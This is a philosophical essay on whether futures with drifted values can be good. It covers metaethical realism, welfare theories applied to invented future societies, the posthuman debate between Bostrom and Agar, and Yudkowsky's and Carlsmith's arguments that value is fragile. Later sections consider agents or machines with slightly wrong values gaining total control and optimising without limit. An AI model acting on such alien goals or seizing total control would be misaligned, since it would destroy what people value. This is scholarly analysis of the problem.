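Realism also allows that the truth about what is good might be far from everyone's values, past, present and future. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) asks whether we might be obliged to maximise the amount of helium. If what we should do doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, nothing seems to guarantee that it will appeal to us. Philosophers might prove that helium is the highest good, and everyone might follow the proof and understand everything about helium, but still have no wish to make any.

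Carlsmith calls the view that permits this "externalist" realism, because it treats understanding what is good and caring about it as separate things. He compares it with two views that connect them:

- **Internalist realism:** anyone who fully understood the good would come to care about it. Civilisations that began with different values would tend to converge as they learned more. Carlsmith finds this the most intuitive kind of realism, but he does not see how learning a fact could reshape a mind's motives regardless of what it cared about before.
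- **Internalist anti-realism:** what a being should do depends on what it would care about if it understood everything. This avoids alienation, but it seems to imply that an ideally coherent paperclipper should make paperclips, even if it has to kill someone to do so.

Carlsmith cares most about the difference between externalist realism and the other two views. On the other two, a person who tries to see the world clearly, to do what she should and to protect what her wisest self would love is pursuing a single project. On externalist realism, she might complete all inquiry and still not care about doing what she should.

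If helium were the highest good, Familiar people and Changed people would be about equally bad, since neither produces much of it. Goals without experience could be the best of the four futures if its machines happened to make helium. We might even have a duty to cause drift by altering our descendants until they loved helium. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who favours externalist realism accepted something close to this, saying that he would regard his indifference to helium as a fault in his motivation and would try to correct it.

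Richard Yetter Chappell defends externalist realism in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021). He argues that fundamental moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, so there is no real chance that they will turn out to be just anything. We may not know all of them, but unless we are sceptics about all moral knowledge, we already know that pain is bad and that helium is not the ultimate good. Chappell thinks realism also better explains what is wrong with maximising helium, which is that people matter and helium does not. This would be so even if someone, after ideal reflection, wanted only helium.

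Chappell thinks the truth can still surprise us in smaller ways. His example is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. A person might find this view reasonable, be almost certain that she would never accept it even on ideal reflection, and yet be wrong to reject it. Chappell counts this in favour of externalist realism, because it allows for such surprises and internalist views do not.

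His answer requires that we have some moral knowledge, and the ancestor argument is a reason to be careful about how much we claim to know. The villager of 1500 may have been as sure about the honour of God as we are about pain. Still, the belief that pain is bad seems much better supported than the belief that everyone should fall in love. A realist can reasonably dismiss the helium future while remaining unsure whether Changed people is better or worse than Familiar people.

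### Which causes of our values count as ours

Many causes shape a person's values, and reflection could start from any selection of them. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, an essay on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson asks which of these causes we embrace and which we reject as random errors. He describes two extremes. One is to endorse every accident that shaped a choice or an intuition. The other is to see oneself as mainly a product of natural selection, acting on both genes and culture, and to adopt continued success in that competition as one's core value. On this view, anything that does not help one's descendants win is an error to remove.

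Suppose Ruth values privacy. She inherited a tendency to embarrassment, grew up in a house with thin walls, and at fourteen read a novel about a stolen diary. If she embraces all these causes, Changed people will seem very foreign to her, and so will most other futures, because few will preserve values with such a particular history. If she cares only about success under selection, she has no objection to households of forty if they leave more surviving descendants than couples do.

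One objection to the second extreme is that what caused a desire need not be what the desire is for. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, but many people want sex for its own sake and use contraception. Learning where the desire came from does not commit them to wanting children instead. Similarly, Ruth can accept that selection shaped her and still not care whether her descendants outnumber everyone else's.

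Most people would probably choose something between the extremes, perhaps keeping what they learned from parents they admired and discarding what they learned from fear. The values they used to choose would also have causes. Their choice would directly affect the fixed reading, because what present people would value on reflection depends on which influences they treat as mistakes. Ruth may find on reflection that life in Changed people would be unbearable if she keeps her embarrassment as part of who she is, but she may hardly mind who reads her letters if she discards it as an accidental effect of thin walls.

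## Whether lives unlike ours can be good lives

One way to judge a future is by how well its inhabitants' lives go for them. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, separates this from how much a being matters morally and from what its life does for others. He defines a posthuman as a being whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity far exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. He assumes that humans and posthumans would matter equally, and argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely good for those who lived them.

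Whether he is right depends partly on what makes a life go well, and hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists disagree about that. One example is Ilo, who lives in Changed people. She shares a house with thirty-nine others, has never been part of a couple, and lets anyone read her letters.

### Pleasure

If we could give each moment of a life a number, positive when it is pleasant and negative when it is painful, a hedonist would take the sum as the value of the life. The sum doesn't depend on what causes the pleasure or what kind of mind feels it. If Ilo enjoys supper with forty people as much as a present person enjoys supper with a spouse, the two suppers are equally good for them. The beings in Unfamiliar minds can have lives as good as either person's. The machines in Goals without experience score zero because they feel nothing, and would even if they resembled us in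 every other way.

For a hedonist, whether resemblance matters depends on what pleasure is. On one account, pleasure is a distinctive feeling that a good meal and a warm bath have in common. The merging in Unfamiliar minds brings a feeling that no human has had. If it lacks the familiar feeling, it contains no pleasure, however much the beings treasure it. On a rival account, a pleasure is any experience that its subject likes for its own sake while having it, so the merging counts. A hedonist who doesn't want to favour human minds has reason to prefer the second account, although it moves her closer to desire theory.

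Anyone judging whether an unfamiliar being's life is good needs to know the scale of its experiences. Bostrom suggests that an experience that would overwhelm a human might be only "spicy" to a posthuman. He also mentions the possibility of beings that respond to gradients of pleasure as we respond to the whole range from pain to pleasure. Such a being would pull its hand out of a fire because burning was less pleasant than not burning. An observer who relied on human behaviour as a guide would wrongly conclude that the being was in agony, though it had never had an experience worse than neutral.

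### Desire

Under desire theory, too, a good life need not resemble ours, because a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants, whatever that is. Ilo wants company and has it, and lacking a husband is no loss to her because she doesn't want one.

Goals without experience is a harder case for desire theories. Its machines have goals and nearly always achieve them, so if a desire is any internal state that steers behaviour towards an outcome, they have some of the best lives imaginable. A desire theorist can avoid this conclusion by counting only the desires of beings that can feel. That rule excludes the machines but not the beings in Unfamiliar minds, so it does not require resemblance to us, as a rule that counted only desires accompanied by something like human longing would.

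Most desire theorists also correct for ignorance and confusion, much as Lewis does, by asking what a person would value if she were perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with the options. Our idea of a rational desire comes from human cases. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and most people think this man is irrational. They may be right, but a desire theorist who dismisses an alien's desires merely because they are strange is again relying on human tastes, now as a test of rationality.

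Before the merging season starts, a being may want to be back at its own work by spring, but the merged mind may want never to separate. Both desires are sincere, and human life has no clear precedent for deciding which one determines how well things go for the being.

### Lists of goods

An objective-list theorist's conclusion about Ilo depends on how the list is worded. Her life lacks a good if the list includes romantic love, but if it includes deep attachment to particular people, she may have more of that good than most of us. The wording also matters for the merged beings. A friend has to be someone else, so a single mind of several thousand members may have no friends for the season, even though its members have never been closer to anyone.

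The theorist also has to say why these goods belong on the list, and one answer is that they fulfil human nature. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, a being does well by developing the capacities of its kind. Bostrom gives the example that it would not be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron, because a thriving clover is doing just as well as a thriving rhododendron.

This view favours resemblance less than it seems to. If every kind has its own nature, we should judge the beings in Unfamiliar minds by theirs, and merging may fulfil it. But Ilo is human. She can still fall in love but waits for the feeling to pass, so she may be leaving a natural capacity unused. If so, her life goes worse than the merged beings' lives, even though they are far less like us. If her descendants lost the ability to fall in love and so belonged to a new kind, their lives would not have this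 defect. A theorist can avoid this result by applying the human list to every being, but would then need to explain why one species' nature sets the standard for the rest.

Bostrom doubts that human nature can support such a list. Plants have interests only metaphorically, in the way a clock "needs" winding, whereas people's interests depend partly on what they care about. If our natural function is to spread our genes, the ideal life for a man today might be to donate as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics, and Bostrom knows of no moral philosopher who believes that. If it is to reason, posthumans could do so at least as well as we do. He also thinks that, because human nature includes much that is bad, we have no reason to call a trait good just because it is part of human nature.

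The theorist could instead list goods that any sufficiently capable mind could have, such as knowledge, achievement and keeping promises. Ilo and the merged beings can both do well on such a list, but so can the machines that build libraries and keep promises, if knowledge and achievement don't require experience. Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what is good for someone may be to have things like knowledge and to take pleasure in them, with neither part having much value without the other. On this view, regardless of how closely they resemble humans, the machines gain nothing because they enjoy nothing, and an ignorant being in permanent bliss gains little.

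### Value as likeness to human experience

None of the three theories, in its most natural form, makes resemblance good in itself, so someone who holds the intrinsic claim needs a separate argument for it. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* offers one. The essayist argues that, in practice, we could not trust a very alien being's report that it was happy, and we might find nothing in it that corresponds to a human brainwave or neurotransmitter. If we called it happy whenever it satisfied its reward function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, then the paperclipper and the switch marked "pleasure" and "pain" could be happy too. The essayist therefore bases value on human experience.

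The examples don't fully support this conclusion. The paperclipper and the switch are unlike humans, but most readers also assume that they feel nothing, and either fact could explain why nobody cares about them. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases in which only one applies. Unfamiliar minds, such as the merged beings, have experiences unlike ours, while the machines with the human charter have aims like ours but no experiences. Anyone who would rescue the merged beings before the machines is treating experience as more important than having aims like ours.

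The essayist proposes connecting the two by defining consciousness as likeness to one's own mind. Since experiments may never settle which things are conscious, the essayist looks at what people mean by the word. People regard humans as conscious, other animals as less conscious the less they resemble us, and computers as conscious only if they work like human minds. A corporation, by contrast, might count as conscious under a definition based on complexity. If consciousness is likeness to our own minds, an experience utterly unlike ours would hardly be an experience, so we could not use unfamiliar minds to tell the two explanations apart.

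The essayist is not very confident of this, and admits the unpleasant consequence that an American would have to regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American. The essayist takes comfort in the thought that humans are so alike that the difference would be negligible. But a stranger's toothache doesn't hurt even slightly less because her upbringing differed from ours.

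The pattern in people's judgments also has a simpler explanation. We are more confident that a chimpanzee feels pain than that a crab does, and we can easily mistake this lower confidence about the crab for a belief that it feels less. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of electrically stimulating a rat's brain. We can infer that the rat enjoys it because the chemical changes resemble those in a happy human brain and because the rat acts as if it wants more. The resemblance helps us detect the pleasure, but the state is good for the rat because it is pleasurable.

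The same commenter applies the essayist's rule to aliens judging us. These imagined aliens enjoy friendship and sex as we do but have never known art, humour, music or a good meal. They feel pain when something cuts or hits them, but nothing like the pain of burning or drowning. If they value experiences only to the extent that those experiences resemble their own, they will try to prevent stabbings everywhere but see no reason to pull a human out of a fire. By the same rule, aliens who felt no pain at all could dismiss every kind of human torture.

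The reversal argument does not depend on objective moral facts, so it still has force even though the essayist, as an anti-realist, could deny that these aliens are objectively wrong and condemn them by human standards. It tests whether the essayist's rule fits what the essayist cares about. A person who objects to burning because of how it feels to the victim would object just as much if she had never been burned. If she follows the likeness rule, her concern for victims depends on which injuries she can imagine.

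A defender could adopt a weaker rule, on which pain is bad in any mind but only human kinds of pleasure are good. The aliens could then no longer ignore torture, but they could still regard all our music and jokes as worthless. The defender would also have to explain why unfamiliar suffering counts when unfamiliar joy does not. The essayist allows that some states could be better than ours, but only by offering more of the same, as purer heroin would.

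### Agar's species-relativism

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a different argument in *Humanity's End* (2010). He opposes radical enhancement but accepts moderate enhancement, which stays within or near the present human range. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), a summary of the book's main arguments, defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. Agar's examples include an intellect far beyond Einstein's and a life far longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.

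He bases the argument on species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post on the book, reconstructs his reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not.
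2. Experiences and ways of living that one species properly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

The last step moves from what may happen to what we should do. Agar supports it with the precautionary principle, the idea that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can rule out a policy. The blog post draws on the philosopher Neil Manson, who treats the principle as a template with three blanks: what counts as damage, how strong the evidence must be, and what remedy to adopt. The conclusion depends on how someone fills them in. If missing out on far better lives counts as damage, a precautionary argument could favour enhancement.

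Species-relativism alone also does not establish the intrinsic claim. The merged beings' lives are not worthless just because they have no value for humans, as a book in Finnish is no worse for being useless to a reader who knows only English. The blog post raises the related question of why we should not switch to a perspective from which posthuman lives do have value. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. He allows that some experiences, such as pain, may matter to every species, so he can avoid the worst results of the reversal argument.

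Agar's argument depends heavily on the boundary between species, and Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that the boundary can support it. Agar uses the standard biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. Blackford replies that these barriers would be mainly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures or classes. He adds that Agar's main worries about very long lives, such as a greater fear of death and weaker attachment to loved ones, would apply even if long-lived people kept having children with everyone else.

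The definition gives odd results when applied to the four futures. Ilo belongs to our species, so the argument gives no reason to object to her way of life, although she has given up much that present people value. The argument would count against a community that kept every human custom but could no longer breed with us, because the definition would exclude it.

Blackford also doubts that there are enough universal human values to decide the matter. Humans everywhere have cared about security, their children and some forms of individual flourishing, but beyond that their values differ widely. Even a longer list of shared values might include a wish to exceed human limits, and it might not include a wish to remain human. Agar could appeal to whatever values he shares with his readers instead of those of the species, which Blackford thinks is how the argument works in practice. The argument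 would then be a form of the standard claim.

Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, treats Agar's argument as an example of evaluative conservatism, the view that we should have some preference for the values in our present way of being even if enhancement promises significant goods. This view is easier to defend because it allows that the new goods are real. It could justify people today in keeping what they have without implying that Ilo, who never had it, is badly off.

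### Goods beyond human experience

Bostrom thinks our experience is a poor guide to what is valuable. *Transhumanist Values* (2005) compares us with chimpanzees, who lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of our relationships. If they valued only what resembled their own experience, they would dismiss most of what we live for. The later paper uses the example of romantic love. Young children can't see why adults make such a fuss about it, and we may be in a similar position towards emotions that our brains cannot produce.

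Bostrom also argues that the ways of living open to posthumans vastly outnumber those open to humans, so it would be surprising if the human ones already included all the best. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. Bostrom says it is reasonable to expect enormously valuable resources there, even before anyone has explored.

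The argument supports a claim about the best posthuman lives, not typical ones, and Bostrom himself says that some would be wretched. Suppose human ways of living score between 3 and 7, and a hundred new ways have random scores between −10 and 10. The best of the hundred will probably score above 9, but their average will be about 0. People who can try each new way and go back will gain a great deal, while a civilisation that drifts into one at random will probably end up worse off.

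Agar has a reason to distrust the exploration itself. According to a review of his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he illustrates "transformative change" with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over sleeping people, who wake with all their memories but with the aliens' values. The victims approve of the change only because it replaced the values that would have made them object. Bostrom expects that we would recognise some posthuman emotions as extremely valuable if we became acquainted with them. Agar can reply that we might approve of these emotions only because experiencing them had changed our values.

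A teenager who falls in love learns what love is like, but puberty has also changed what she wants. Her enthusiasm for love therefore comes partly from new knowledge and partly from a new taste. Most of us trust it anyway. One reason may be that she can explain love to her younger brother in terms of things he already cares about, such as having someone on his side. If the merged beings could explain the appeal of merging in terms of anything we care about, that would be some evidence that they had learned something. If they could only report that they now liked it, we couldn't tell whether they had learned something or their tastes had simply changed.

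Bostrom claims that posthuman goods might be goods by our own values. On Lewis's theory, which he relies on, the merging is already one of your values if you would want to want it once you knew what it was like and had thought clearly about it. Someone could therefore judge by human standards alone and still rank Unfamiliar minds above Familiar people. However, only a mind that is able to merge can become perfectly acquainted with the merging, and it is unclear whether that mind's preferences would still be yours. Vaccari (2019) argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman* that the case for becoming posthuman needs a universal basis for judging value, and that attempts to supply one fail.

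Becoming a different kind of being also raises problems that don't arise for someone who already is one. Bostrom gives the example of an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Turning into Haydn might still not be good for Bloggs, since he might not survive the loss of his memories, goals and personality. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* gives a similar example, in which its author would regard becoming Mike, a contented farmer with different politics, as almost as bad as death. Bostrom thinks that a person could survive a gradual change that added abilities without removing old ones. The problem hardly arises for drift over many generations, because someone like Ilo did not have to stop being anyone else in order to live as she does.

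### Comparing lives when tastes differ

Nora is a present-day historian with a happy marriage and a quiet study. The table scores her life and Ilo's from 0 to 10 on four things and shows how much weight each woman gives each one.

| | Nora's weights | Ilo's weights | Nora's life | Ilo's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic love | 0.35 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0.25 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Company | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4 | 9 |
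| Understanding | 0.20 | 0.40 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total by Nora's weights** | | | **6.55** | **3.65** |
| **Total by Ilo's weights** | | | **4.80** | **8.60** |

Ilo has a poor life by Nora's values and an excellent one by her own. Each woman thinks her own life is better. Scoring each life by its owner's values gives Ilo 8.60 and Nora 6.55, but these scores are comparable only if the two scales use the same unit. Both sets of weights add up to 1, which treats the two women as having equally much at stake in getting what they value. If Ilo's people care about everything half as intensely as we do, her 8.60 is equivalent to only 4.30 on Nora's scale, and Nora is better off.

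The economist John Harsanyi, who wrote about changing tastes in the 1950s in *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes*, had a general method for comparing people's positions. We imagine being in another person's position with that person's tastes, and ask whether we would prefer that to our own position with our own tastes. Nora should therefore imagine being someone who loves the noise of a house of forty, rather than imagining herself miserable there. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were possible because people share the same basic psychology, and their tastes differ because of things like upbringing, which we can allow for. He later called this assumption the similarity postulate. It is plausible for Ilo, who has human senses and emotions, but we have little reason to accept it for the merged beings. Resemblance here affects whether we can compare their lives with ours, but not how good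 their lives are.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses choices that change the chooser's preferences. In his example, you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. He concludes that whether a life is a prudent choice does not depend on how you would feel about it if you never led it. If Nora were deciding whether to join a household like Ilo's, her present distaste would not count against it, provided she would be glad once she lived there. Bykvist is writing about one person's prudence, but a similar rule for whole generations would exclude much of our disapproval of Changed people, because we will never lead their lives.

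We cannot use the rule to set aside all of it. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit a large estate. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears he will lose his ideals as he ages. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

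The older man might be perfectly happy if he kept the land, so the younger one has little prudential reason to stop him. But the younger man's ideals are about the peasants, who need the land however its owner comes to feel. Nora's objections to Changed people may also be of two kinds. If she thinks it sad that Ilo has no husband, Ilo's own view seems a good answer. But if she fears that children suffer when forty people raise them, Ilo's contentment doesn't address that fear.

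In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose Nora considers only her present and future selves. If she stays as she is, both give her life 6.55. If she joins the household and acquires Ilo's values, her present self gives the new life 3.65 and her future self gives it 8.60. With equal weights the average is about 6.13, so she should stay. If her future self has more than about 59 percent of the weight, she should join. She might reasonably give less weight to a future self who has little in common with her. Resemblance would then affect what she should choose, but it wouldn't make Ilo's life any worse.

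### Preferences designed to be satisfied

If people's lives are good when they get what they value, it could be easy to make excellent lives by creating people who value very little. Imagine Kit, whose designers made him want only lukewarm soup, a dry bed, and permission to tick a box every evening. He gets all three every day, so by his own values his life is close to perfect.

For a hedonist, how good Kit's life is depends on how he feels. If he merely has no complaints, his life contains little pleasure and isn't very good. If his designers gave him intense and lasting joy at every spoonful, his life is wonderful, and a hedonist's only objection is that the same resources might have produced even more joy. Many people find this hard to accept for the same reason that they would refuse Nozick's experience machine.

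Desire theorists have more trouble with Kit. If they measure the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, he scores three out of three and most of us do worse. If they measure the total, weighted by strength, he scores lower, but his designers could give him thousands of strong desires that are just as easy to satisfy. Parfit showed the problem with using the total by imagining an offer to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you would always have a supply at hand. The addiction would enormously increase your total of satisfied desires, but few people would think it had improved their lives.

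Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's life as a whole. Most of us would prefer a life without the addiction, so satisfying the cravings adds nothing. But Kit's designers could also have made him prefer his life as a whole. Requiring him to be fully informed does not help if they made him so that he would still choose soup after learning everything about music and friendship. A desire theorist must then either accept that Kit lives well or object to the way he got his desires.

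An objective-list theorist can say directly that Kit lacks knowledge, friendship and achievement. But she has to be careful, because outsiders often underrate lives they have not lived. Bostrom points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also describes a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 41 percent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. The patients were willing to give up significantly less time than the people who spoke for them assumed. Adaptation to circumstances is therefore not enough reason to distrust someone's contentment.

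Unlike Kit, who has nothing to compare his life with, most people who became paraplegic as adults remember walking. They can compare the two conditions, and they still have many of the values that once made them fear paraplegia. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, a page from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, shows that defenders of enhancement also see the difficulty. According to the reply to Agar on that page, most transhumanists would be satisfied if each of us found our own set of local values, "human or not". The reply adds that transhumanists need an account of the good life to be sure that they are enhancing people and not simply changing them, and it raises the question of when altering one's own brain amounts to selling oneself into slavery.

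Kit's designers could let him spend a year with a wider range of desires and then choose which life to keep. If he went back to the soup, that would be better evidence of a good life than his present contentment is, although he would be choosing with values he had acquired during that year.

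## Why a small departure might lose most of the value

The thesis that value is fragile holds that getting one component of human values wrong can remove most of a future's value, even if everything else is right. In Changed people, the future differs from the present in only a few ways. Its inhabitants have given up romantic love and privacy, but they still have friends, music, jokes and arguments about fairness. If the thesis is true, we can't infer that this future keeps most of its value just because it keeps so much of what we care about.

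### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known statement of the thesis is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the agents that shape it inherit human morals, and human ways of revising morals, reliably and in detail. He only sketches the defence, and says a full one would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

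1. Human values have many separate components.
2. Some of these components are vital: a future that lacked just one of them would be worth almost nothing.
3. Most possible minds lack some vital component, and intelligence or success would not lead them to acquire it.
4. Valuable things come about only when some agent values them and acts to produce them.
5. So if the agents that shape the future have not inherited human values in detail, their future will very probably lack something vital.
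6. So that future will very probably be worth almost nothing.

The second step relies on examples. In the first, a civilisation shares all our values except our dislike of repetition. Its members find the best possible afternoon and replay it identically until the stars burn out. (In Yudkowsky's version, a single mind does this.) Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but feels nothing, much like the machines in Goals without experience, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He adds that only some losses would be this serious.

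Yudkowsky argues that a mind judges what is pointless by the values it has. This is his reply to the many readers who resist the third step because they think a very intelligent mind would notice that endless repetition is pointless. Suppose a woman will eat out in the same town for a thousand nights and cares only about how good each dinner is. She might try twenty restaurants and then eat at the best one for the remaining 980 nights, because exploring is useful to her only until she has probably found the best. Human boredom also makes us want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as an accident of how evolution built us.

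The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Evolution has no values, yet it produced creatures that feel joy and love their children. Yudkowsky calls this outcome morally miraculous, and he could reply that we should not expect such luck twice. But some readers have objected that natural selection would probably produce something like pleasure and pain again. If humans died out and octopuses evolved a civilisation with science and music, these readers would find a good deal of value in it. Millidge's claim that competition tends to produce affection and curiosity supports their objection. The fourth step may hold for a designed mind that has never had to live among equals, but not for the descendants of social animals.

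Yudkowsky's position is a version of the standard claim, combined with a prediction that agents who did not inherit our values would do badly by that standard. It does not commit him to the intrinsic claim, because he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he couldn't understand, and so could rank Unfamiliar minds very highly. But he argues that a taste for strange and varied beings is itself a human value, and that most of the minds that might replace us would not share it.

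### Having many parts and depending on each

Either of the first two steps could be true without the other. A person might recognise twenty goods, each worth 5 percent of a perfect future, and add them up. Her values are complicated, but a future that lacked only one of these goods would still be worth 95 percent of a perfect one. A hedonist's values are simple because he values only pleasure, but a future without it would be worth nothing to him.

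Yudkowsky's examples support the second step only for the components they remove, which are novelty, contact with reality and experience. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's observation that these are quite specific ways of being slightly different from us. Yudkowsky elsewhere makes the broader claim that if we wrote an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began altering it at random, the value of the result would fall rapidly. The three examples don't show this. Ilo's life in Changed people has novelty, real friends and plenty of feeling, so someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's judgments about the three examples and still not know whether the loss of romance removes a twentieth of her future's value or nearly all of it.

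People also disagree about the examples. Suppose the perfect afternoon is worth 10 units, and the civilisation replays it a thousand times. A hedonist who applies the total view counts 10,000 units. Someone who thinks each repetition adds a tenth as much as the one before counts about 11.1, however long the replays continue. The hedonist can agree that the civilisation has lost a component of ordinary human values but deny that it has lost anything important.

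### What strong optimisation does

A small difference in values does little harm while people have little power to act on it. Suppose a society divides 100 units of effort between comfort and variety, and that the result, by our values, is worth comfort multiplied by variety. An even split is best and gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. The society's rulers care only about comfort, but custom prevents them from moving more than 10 units from variety to comfort. The result is 60 × 40 = 2,400, a loss of 4 percent. If better technology later lets them move all the effort to comfort, the result is 100 × 0 = 0, although their values have stayed the same.

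If the rulers had cared slightly about variety, they might have stopped at 90 units of comfort and 10 of variety. The result would be 900, or 36 percent of the best. Strong optimisation is therefore most dangerous when the optimiser gives something no weight and can gain by using it up.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith sets out the general argument, which he considers the closest thing to a formal case for fragility. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Over a limited range of options, the true measure of value and a slightly wrong one usually agree. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where they may not. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better than one chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter usually has little value.

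Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the region. Similarly, utilitarians and religious moralists agree about giving to charity and not robbing the poor, but their theories diverge when taken further. In Alexander's caricature, utilitarians end up filling the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious end up spending all their time singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

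Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why the two measures diverge. In a follow-up essay, he defines value fragility as a relation between two agents whose values differ slightly after reflection, where a future that one optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. He identifies several conditions that affect whether this holds.

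- **Intensity.** The agent in control must push its values to extremes. Someone who wants to make at least one paperclip can do so and leave the rest of the universe alone, but someone who wants as many as possible cannot.
- **Indifference to others.** If the agent gives some weight to how things go by other agents' values, it will tend to leave room for what they care about. This helps less if what they care about needs enormous resources.
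- **What the judge thinks of a random universe.** A person whose main concern is to prevent suffering may be content with a universe of paperclips or rocks, since neither can suffer.

Sharing power among many agents may not by itself make the future better. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they may divide the universe peacefully and fill it with those objects. Carlsmith notes that many people still expect a future with many powers to go better, but he has not found a convincing explanation for this.

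### The same argument between humans

The argument from Goodhart's law isn't limited to machines or aliens, and Carlsmith asks how many humans it also counts against. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, may read the same books and go to the same parties. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Even classical utilitarians could split over slightly different ideas of the perfect pleasure. Egoists would diverge even more, since each wants good things for themselves.

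Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in an experience machine. On Yudkowsky's view, their ethics would destroy all value. The same reasoning applies to changes within one person, whose values may shift a little when she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion. If any small difference in values would destroy the value of the future, she should not trust the future even to herself a week from now.

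Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, but he says the premises lead to it unless someone qualifies them. Either fragility is overstated, or most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to one another. The main way to avoid both options is to predict that humans would share the same values after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. His guess in the follow-up essay is relatively hopeful. He would not be surprised if the futures that various other people would choose after reflection were very good by his own values.

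The dilemma applies to drift. If a value distance of 0.01 is enough to make one population's ideal future worthless to another, Nora and her husband probably already differ by more than that. After ten thousand years the inhabitants of Familiar people certainly would, so Familiar people and Changed people would both be worth almost nothing to us, and resemblance would give us no reason to prefer either. If it takes a distance of 0.3, both futures may keep their value. Fragility supports a preference for familiar futures only if the damage begins at a distance reached in Changed people but not in Familiar people, and neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the general argument establishes that.

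Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger depends on the assumption that one agent gains total control and optimises without limit. People with different values now live together partly because laws, rivals and lack of power prevent any of them from doing this. A commenter on his essay argues that each newborn child has different values from ours and will reduce our share of power, yet few of us would be better off with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. The commenter concludes that something is wrong with an argument that treats every newcomer with different values as a loss. Trade and shared institutions explain why newcomers usually benefit us, but they would protect us less from successors who had no need to trade.

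### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could do so much damage. They suppose that the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If the value of a future is the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, a future of happy and free clones would have little value because it would score badly on diversity. If four factors score 1 and a fifth scores 0.1, their product is 0.1, a loss of nine tenths of the possible value. Someone who averaged the scores instead would get 0.82 and call the future excellent.

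The essay applies the model to an unplanned future by drawing each factor at random, with every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of their product halves with each added factor. With five factors it is about 0.03. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, gives a value of 0.034 for a future at the 75th percentile and 0.48 for one at the 99.9th percentile. So a future better than three quarters of the alternatives is still worth very little compared with the best ones.

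In this model, a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile, which has a product of about 0.64. A "mostly-great" future has at least half that value, so its product must be at least 0.32. Only about 0.6 percent of the random futures meet that threshold.

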